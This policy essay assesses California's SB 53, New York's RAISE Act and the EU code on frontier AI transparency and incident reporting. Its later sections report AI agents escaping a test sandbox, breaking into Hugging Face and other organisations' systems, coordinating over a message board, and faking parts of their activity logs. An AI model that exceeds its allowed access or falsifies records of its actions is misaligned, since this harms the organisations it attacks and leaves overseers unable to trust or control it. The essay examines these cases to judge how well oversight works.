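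People who wanted federal rules disagreed about the exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze and warned that the industry would use it in court against state measures.

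Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws.

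For the largest companies, the federal replacement would probably cost more than the state laws. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would also have to pay a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. Large developers would also have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which California and New York do not require. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

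The bill would also cover well-funded laboratories with few customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. For a developer at that minimum, $560,000 of paperwork is 3.4% of average annual revenue but only 0.17% of average annual AI spending. Spending is the fairer comparison for such companies because they spend investors' money long before they earn much.

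LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Under the rewritten bill, companies would still have to follow any stricter state rule, so much of the duplication they complain about could remain.

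As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December, neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and the head of the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate doubted that any bill would be comprehensive. Large developers therefore have to budget for both state laws in 2027.

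## Judging the published frameworks and model reports

If the paperwork costs a large developer well under 1% of its revenue, the published documents don't have to achieve much to justify it. They do have to change somebody's decision now and then, and that depends on five questions:

- Is the information new, or had the company already published it?
- Is it specific enough for a reader to tell when the company breaks its word?
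- Can anyone outside the company check it?
- Can a reader compare it with what other companies publish?
- Does anyone use it?

### Old thresholds in new documents

Little of the material was new. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that had published a safety policy by December 2025, before SB 53 applied. It was also unclear which of these companies the law covered. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer on 26 January 2026.

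OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect, and said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). The new document is also the public summary of the framework that the company keeps under the European code. The table compares the new document's treatment of cyberattacks with that of the Preparedness Framework.

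| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest level | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | "Tier 2": nearly the same definition |
| Highest level | "Critical": the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | "Tier 3": nearly the same definition |
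| Consequence at the highest level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Internal use | From "High" upwards, safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour, on a disputed condition | Covered "in some cases", with no safeguard tied to a level |

OpenAI copied the definitions almost word for word but left out the explicit promise to halt development. The new framework says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not be. If OpenAI wanted to keep training such a model, it could still argue that it had never promised to stop. The full version that OpenAI must give the European AI Office may be stricter, because the code forbids continuing development when the risk is unacceptable.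 The public cannot read that version.

Other parts of OpenAI's framework are too vague to violate. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment", and it "may" consult outside experts. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. The highest tier for loss of control includes models stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. An outsider could hardly prove that a model had reached that tier, and OpenAI itself might struggle to show that it hadn't.

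The law did add some practical information. OpenAI names the legal entities responsible in California and Europe, explains how staff decide whether an incident is reportable, and promises a public log of material changes.

Anthropic also keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic says much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years, and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Google DeepMind instead extended its existing framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index credits five American companies with publishing fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so the laws probably made these documents longer.

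Keeping two documents has a legal advantage. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks the framework it wrote for the law, so the company can put its most demanding promises in the other document. The ban on false statements still applies to what it says elsewhere about catastrophic risk, but a company that makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement.

### What one model report contains

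OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) shows what a detailed model report can offer. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as "High" for cybersecurity because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The card describes three tests, in which the model solves hacking puzzles, attacks web applications with real vulnerabilities, and carries out a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

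The results are fairly specific. The model succeeded 90% of the time on the web test, compared with 87% for its predecessor, though OpenAI admits that technical problems limited the test to 34 of the 40 challenges. OpenAI also says the simulated network lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target, so a model could do well on all three tests and still fail against a real company.

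An outside researcher with access to the model could try to repeat the web test, because the benchmark is public. The network test is harder to check because OpenAI built it for its own use. Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic has its own system of tiers and SB 53 does not require a "High" rating at one company to mean the same as a similar rating at another.

OpenAI had already published similar cards for several models in 2025, so little of the credit for this card is due to the law. But the law makes such reports compulsory, which matters for models like GPT-4.1 that OpenAI had released without one.

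### What the independent scores show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement and dates from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information that a developer could disclose, from the sources of its training data to the effects of its models on users. The average was 40.69 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

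Part of the fall is due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and scored several companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index also provides rare evidence of how companies respond to a standard request for information. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, the companies revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The next year, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. A standard request evidently gets companies to disclose more, but they can stop answering if it is voluntary. SB 53 solves that problem by making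 publication compulsory, but it does not provide a common format.

SB 53 is unlikely to raise these scores much. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use, and the law does not require them to publish any of this.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has a panel of seven experts grade companies in six areas. One is the quality of their safety frameworks, which is closer to what the law covers. The table compares the grades in the institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) with those from July 2026.

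| Safety-framework grade | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Average on the American grade scale, where A is 4.0 | 1.90 | 1.94 |

The average grade barely changed in the first months of SB 53. This is a crude before-and-after comparison, since the panel only considered evidence up to 3 June, six days after OpenAI published its new framework. The grades also reflect more than published documents. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D− without publishing a framework, because the reviewers took China's regulations into account. One of the seven reviewers is the president of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53.

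Even so, OpenAI's framework supports the panel's main complaint. The panel found that companies had written more but that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

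### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published two months later in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

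SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing the pledge, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy and the law's rules on changes apply only to the legally required framework. If the pledge had been in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the law would have required the company to keep it until it published a revised version. Anthropic could still have made the change, but it would have had to justify it publicly.

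Anthropic's decision can be defended because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor overtake it, and because readers learn more from an honest conditional pledge than from an absolute one the company would not keep. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, so the new condition will tend to excuse Anthropic when competition is most intense.

The public reaction was modest too. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. In the same report, it raised the company's grade for safety frameworks and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. If every leading company backs away from its pledges, customers who disapprove have few alternatives. Publication made these changes visible, but there is no sign that it slowed them.

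### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 should hold a company to a promise more strictly while the promise is still in force. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex tested this within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework. If a model was rated "High" for cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against it deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, but the group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

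OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts agreed. It had explained its interpretation in the model's system card.

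Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

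The dispute is good evidence that publication is useful, up to a point. A small outside group found a possible breach by comparing two public documents, and OpenAI had to explain itself. Before 2026 it could have treated the complaint as criticism of a voluntary policy. But outsiders could not settle the dispute, because the answer depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own rule and judged its own tests. Companies have considerable control over what their promises mean if they can clarify ambiguous ones on the day they release a model.

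California's Attorney General could demand the evidence. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no action over this release since then. In November, California sued OpenAI with a broader complaint about the development and testing of advanced models.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not have deterred OpenAI in any case. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The smaller developer in the earlier example lost $3.8 million from a two-week delay, so it would save money by breaking its framework to avoid the delay, even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for three violations. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does, but only if people notice the violations.

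The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that at least one model had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston conceded that the wording was disputable, because the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say whether the models met the threshold but promised a technical report, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026).

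It also became less clear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is legally binding. In February, Fortune described its commitments as legally binding in California. By July, after OpenAI had published a separate document for SB 53, Fortune called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. A court might still decide that the Preparedness Framework counts as part of the company's legal framework, but the separate document gives OpenAI a reasonable argument that it does not.

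Other states responded to the attack without a law like SB 53. Fifteen attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). So a state can investigate a developer under its general powers, but a published framework gives it something specific to compare with the company's conduct.

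### Who checks the claims

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, predicted much of this before SB 53 took effect. It called the law a good first step but objected that nobody would systematically check whether companies kept their commitments. The state would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also pointed out that a company could lawfully write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that discovered a serious danger in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

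Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion by scoring the law against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rates three principles "partial", five "vague" and two "absent", and none gets the top rating. Counting "absent" as 0, "vague" as 1, "partial" as 2 and the top rating as 3, the total is 11 out of 30. This is a little unfair, because the law loses points on subjects it was never meant to cover, such as intellectual property in training data. The low score for accountability is more relevant, because SB 53 requires no independent audit. The analysis therefore describes the law as offering "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is necessary.

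Defenders answer that a stricter law would probably not have passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach", and CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Stanford analysis acknowledges that California had already rejected mandatory audits and limits on deployment when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Political limits may explain why the law is weak, but they do not make the published claims more reliable.

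Outsiders can check some claims without an audit. They can see whether a report appeared on time, whether its contents match the framework, and whether a company has changed a threshold. But only somebody inside the company is likely to know whether staff ran the tests that the report describes, or whether managers ignored a bad result.

### Whether employees can fill the gap

Those insiders may get little help, according to Winshell's article for the San Francisco Public Press. Early drafts of SB 53 covered board members and officers, but late amendments limited the new protection to safety staff. Under comparable federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, any employee or contractor can report any safety hazard. California's health care law even protects patients who report unsafe care.

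Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough. LawAI shares this worry. If an employee expects a model to kill 49 people, the expected harm is below the threshold, and few people could estimate the toll of an unprecedented accident so precisely. LawAI also regrets the loss of protection for contractors, because developers often hire them to find weaknesses in models by attacking them.

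But covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before anybody is hurt, so the newspaper goes too far when it says the protection applies only after harm has occurred. SB 53 also made several kinds of corporate dishonesty illegal, so California's older whistleblower law now covers other employees who report them. LawAI concludes that any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken its framework, lied about it or concealed a critical safety incident can now tell the Attorney General. An engineer who knew that a promised test never took place would therefore have protection even if safety was not part of the job.

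This is the law's best answer to the complaint about verification, but if a company never promised to run the test, the engineer has no violation to report. A vague framework therefore hinders whistleblowers as well as outside critics.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower wording, telling the newspaper that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Concern for trade secrets would justify rules on how to report and to whom. It is a weaker reason to exclude a contractor who reports a danger confidentially to the Attorney General, since the law could require the state to keep any trade secrets confidential.

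Under SB 53, the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the law's other duties. An employee can also sue for damages, which a company might take more seriously. But many employees have much of their wealth in company shares, and SB 53 does not address contracts that let an employer take those shares back. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in 2024 that departing staff had risked losing all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

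The anonymous internal channel may prove more useful than the right to report to the state. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. A concern that reaches a board member early could prevent a bad release without a public dispute. Outsiders would never learn of such a success, which is one reason the law's benefits are hard to measure.

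The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, but New York's general labour law offers protection that is broader than California's in some respects. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and LawAI notes that it extends to contractors. However, these rights depend on which state's employment law applies, and many of the people who build frontier models work in California.

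### What disclosure has achieved in other industries

Economists have measured the effects of disclosure laws in other fields, with mixed results. In one famous success, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene in 1998 and made them display the grade to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food-related illness then fell by about 20%.

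The finding did not hold up when researchers re-examined it with better data. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) shows that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades appeared, and that illness also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules. If researchers can misjudge the effect of a simple letter grade on thousands of restaurants, nobody should expect a clear answer about a handful of AI developers after one year.

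The evidence from mining is more encouraging. Since 2010, publicly traded American companies have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, even though a government agency already published the same records. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to do this. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

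This weakens the argument that a law requiring companies to repeat what they have already published achieves nothing. Information can change behaviour when it reaches investors and managers who had overlooked it. But government inspectors had recorded the mines' violations, and every mine reported the same categories, so managers could not improve the numbers by redefining them. By contrast, SB 53 lets a developer choose its own tests, set its own thresholds and write its own summary. Its nearest equivalent to the mining rule is the duty to show employees' safety concerns to officers and directors every quarter. Those people can act on the concerns, but the duty gives investors and customers nothing they can use to compare developers.

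## Judging incident reporting against the events of 2026

A company can word its framework so vaguely that nobody can prove the company violated it, but it has less control over an incident, especially one with a victim outside the company. In 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These events show which incidents the three measures would have captured, how quickly, and who would have learned of them.

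### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated test environment. The models, running as agents that plan and act without human direction, escaped onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

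Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The table shows when each deadline would have expired if all three measures had applied and the reporting periods had begun on 20 July, when OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents. The attack dates come from *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing in Sacramento.

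| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out some 17,600 hacking actions |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributes the attack to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | New York's 72 hours end |
| 25 July | The EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach end |
| 4 August | California's 15 days end |

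The New York deadline is hypothetical because the RAISE Act does not apply until 2027. OpenAI's voluntary announcement came before all three deadlines. Anyone who read the news could have known of OpenAI's role two weeks before a California report would have been due.

The clock might have started earlier, however, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. Under New York's "reasonable belief" rule, as described by the insurance publisher IRMI, the clock could have started before OpenAI finished investigating. But if the early signs were only escapes inside OpenAI's own network, they would not have started the clock under any of the three measures, because none requires a separate report on a near miss.

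### Whether the attack met the definitions

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, told legislators that the OpenAI case had not met SB 53's threshold (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). His conclusion is hard to dispute for three of the law's four kinds of incident. The clauses on weight theft and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Nobody has reported damage approaching $1 billion either.

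The answer is less clear for the fourth kind, deception of the developer, which requires no injury. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs is a natural example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, but the law has two further conditions.

One condition is that the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, not deception, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

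The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that the attack had required three unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards and a highly persistent prototype meant only for internal use. OpenAI could therefore argue that the episode reveals little about the danger from its products. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing a model as well as deploying it. Agents that attack a real company and falsify the record are at least some evidence that a much larger unsupervised attack has become more likely. A court could reasonably decide either way.

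Snow gave his view before METR published its findings. In September, Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statement is true but does not explain why falsified logs would fall outside the deception clause.

Others overlooked the clause too. The committee's background paper describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, with no mention of deception. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said that a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although the law requires only one injured person. The committee reviewed the bill and still misread the definition, so a company deciding whether to file a report can easily misread it too.

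New York uses the same four kinds of incident, so the same doubt would remain there after January, with less time to resolve it. The EU code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt or deceived. The attack clearly met that definition, provided the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the Act's research exemption because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available.

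### Incidents that surfaced later

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs of its cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, and it disclosed them on 30 July. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that an outside partner had run the tests and that the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

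None of the three cases appears to qualify under SB 53. Guru said no customer data was affected and described a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, not a model deceiving its developer. One case involved a model that was not a frontier model. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Guru asked whether the compute threshold should come down, now that less capable models can also do dangerous things.

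The Anthropic cases show a limit of any reporting deadline. Whether the deadline runs from discovery, awareness or reasonable belief, a company that never searches its logs may never trigger it. None of the three measures specifies how often a developer should look for past incidents.

They are also the best evidence so far that information about incidents is useful. Within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, a competitor had searched its records and found and disclosed three break-ins. It also halted the tests. A confidential report to California might not have had the same effect. In the text published by Counsel Stack, the statute's clause on sharing reports does not mention other developers, who may be making the same mistake, or the organisation that was attacked.

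Other incidents took longer to become public. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. KQED had pointed out in July that models from Google, Meta and others might have escaped even though the companies had not reported it. Meta disclosed a breakout within days, and in September Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model. The Australian government learned on 10 September about a June incident involving its Medicare portal, at least 72 days after it happened. Even if that incident had met California's definition, the report would have gone to Cal OES, and the law's clause on sharing does not mention foreign governments.

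| Incident | When outsiders learned of it | SB 53 | RAISE Act, if it had applied | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | No, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception clause | Same test; due 23 July | Yes, if the Act covers escaped test models; due 25 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | 30 July | Apparently not | Apparently not | If the breaches were serious; due 4 August at the latest |
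| OpenAI and a German website, May | Early September, from the press | No, according to Mission Local | Same test | If the breach was serious; due five days after OpenAI became aware |
| Google's Gemini, May | September | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or reportable deception | Same test | If it caused a listed harm; deadline depends on the harm |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | 10 September (Australian government) | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or reportable deception | Same test | If it caused a listed harm and the Act covers it |

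### What the authorities received

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow did not answer yes or no, but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents from public disclosures that were voluntary, not required by law.

No report to Cal OES about any of these incidents appears to be public. Someone may still have filed one, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. Legislators receive the reports only if officials choose to pass them on. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials may have known more than they said in public.

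More is known about Europe, where OpenAI and Anthropic both filed incident reports, according to Virkkunen. Those reports are confidential too, so outsiders cannot tell whether they arrived on time. She complained that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, which suggests that the reports were incomplete or late, or that the companies did not consider every case reportable.

There are good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, and a company may be more candid if its competitors and opponents in court cannot read its reports. Before passing on a report, Californian officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. But secrecy also means the public cannot tell whether a company had no incidents or failed to report them, or whether officials acted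 on the reports they received.

Cal OES's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, due on 1 January 2027, may help a little. It must be anonymous, and with so few frontier developers, almost any detail could identify the company, so it may contain little more than a number. But even a count of zero for 2026 could show legislators how little the law's definition captures. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

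Cal OES also seems to have been still learning its job when the incidents happened. Snow said that after the incidents his staff had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was still preparing standard procedures for responding to reports. By then the law had been in effect for seven months. The office has gained at least some expertise, since one of the Carnegie study's writers has joined it, according to Singer and colleagues' list of contributors.

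### The missing near misses

The injury requirement is the main weakness of California's incident reporting. It means that the state may hear of a dangerous pattern only after someone gets hurt. A simple calculation shows how long that could take. If each loss of control has a probability p of injuring someone, and the incidents are independent, then:

chance that n incidents produce no injury = (1 − p)^n

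The less often escapes cause injury, the longer the state has to wait for information about them. If one incident in 50 injured somebody, the first injury would come, on average, with the 50th incident, and there would be a 20% chance that 80 incidents passed without an injury. In that case, the loss-of-control clause would have produced no reports. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and some of those incidents might be reportable as deception.

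An earlier report might have brought outside scrutiny before the Hugging Face attack. If the law had covered escapes inside a company's own network and OpenAI had detected one on 31 May, its report would have been due by 15 June, 24 days before the attack began. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but it could have asked what the company was doing about the problem and alerted federal agencies. OpenAI might also have fixed its test environment sooner if it had needed to explain the escape to somebody outside the company. The attack might still have happened, because Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had known of similar behaviour for weeks and had been unable to fix it in time.

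The injury requirement excludes escapes that harm nobody, and near misses like these provide much of the evidence that the report behind SB 53 recommended gathering before a disaster. The case for the requirement is that Cal OES is an emergency office, such an escape is not an emergency, and other laws already deal with computer crime. That would be persuasive if incident reports served only to organise a response to disasters.

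The law's procedure for keeping up with technology may not fix this. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations only have to cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature can still change the definition of a critical safety incident, but the law does not require anyone to recommend a change.

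Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the attack if Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim now. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues more cautiously that the bill would have let California begin to set up mandatory audits and require companies to take measures against loss of control. Audits might have found weaknesses in the test environment before the agents did, while even a perfect incident report is written after the incident.

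### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls this the first such request from a major AI laboratory. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security controls.

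The proposal would have filled part of the gap. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, and the definition does not require an injury. But the wording that Engadget quotes requires developers to monitor models, not to report what they find. If the reporting duty stayed the same, a developer could detect and record an escape without telling anyone.

The proposed definition is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that take over a website without obtaining confidential information. In another OpenAI incident, disclosed a day before the company acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The definition would probably not cover this incident, because posting on a public site does not require breaking into it. It also would not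 cover a model that damaged its own developer's systems.

People disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Calvin welcomed the request because, he wrote, the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The Next Web describes the request as a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 had criticised fragmented state regulation without naming SB 53.

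The request seems to have come too late. OpenAI published it ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and there is no public sign that legislators adopted the amendment. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed to secure enough reporting of serious incidents. A new legislature could take up the proposal in 2027, but it does not bind companies in the meantime. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed.

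### Would broader reporting help?

A broader definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports. Anthropic's review suggests that this depends largely on the wording. A duty to report every unexpected action in a test might cover thousands of the 141,000 logs reviewed, whereas a duty to report unauthorised access to someone else's systems would have covered three cases.

Bonta's figure allows a rough estimate of the cost, although he did not say what he counted as an incident. If one company filed 80 reports a year and each took 30 hours at $200 an hour, the total would be $480,000. That would add considerably to the earlier estimate of $560,000 for all of a large developer's paperwork, but it would still be only 0.1% of revenue for the smallest large developer. The state would receive one or two reports a week, which a small team could read. If eight companies each filed 80 reports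 a year, that team would receive about 12 a week and would probably have to sort them by severity.

A clear definition is harder to write. Lindsay told legislators that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, which depend on whether a model is following the objective it was given and whether people can contain it. Three weeks after OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents, he said he could not classify it while the investigation continued. If a company may wait for a final classification, a 15-day deadline has little effect. New York's reasonable-belief rule limits this delay, and a broader Californian definition would need a similar rule. A test based on observable facts, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, would also leave less room for dispute than "loss of control".

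Another objection is that voluntary disclosure works better. Bauer-Kahan herself said that the companies' announcements had probably told the state more than SB 53's short required reports would have. OpenAI also shared lessons with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, and invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. A badly designed reporting duty could make companies less open if their lawyers advised them to say no more than the law requires.

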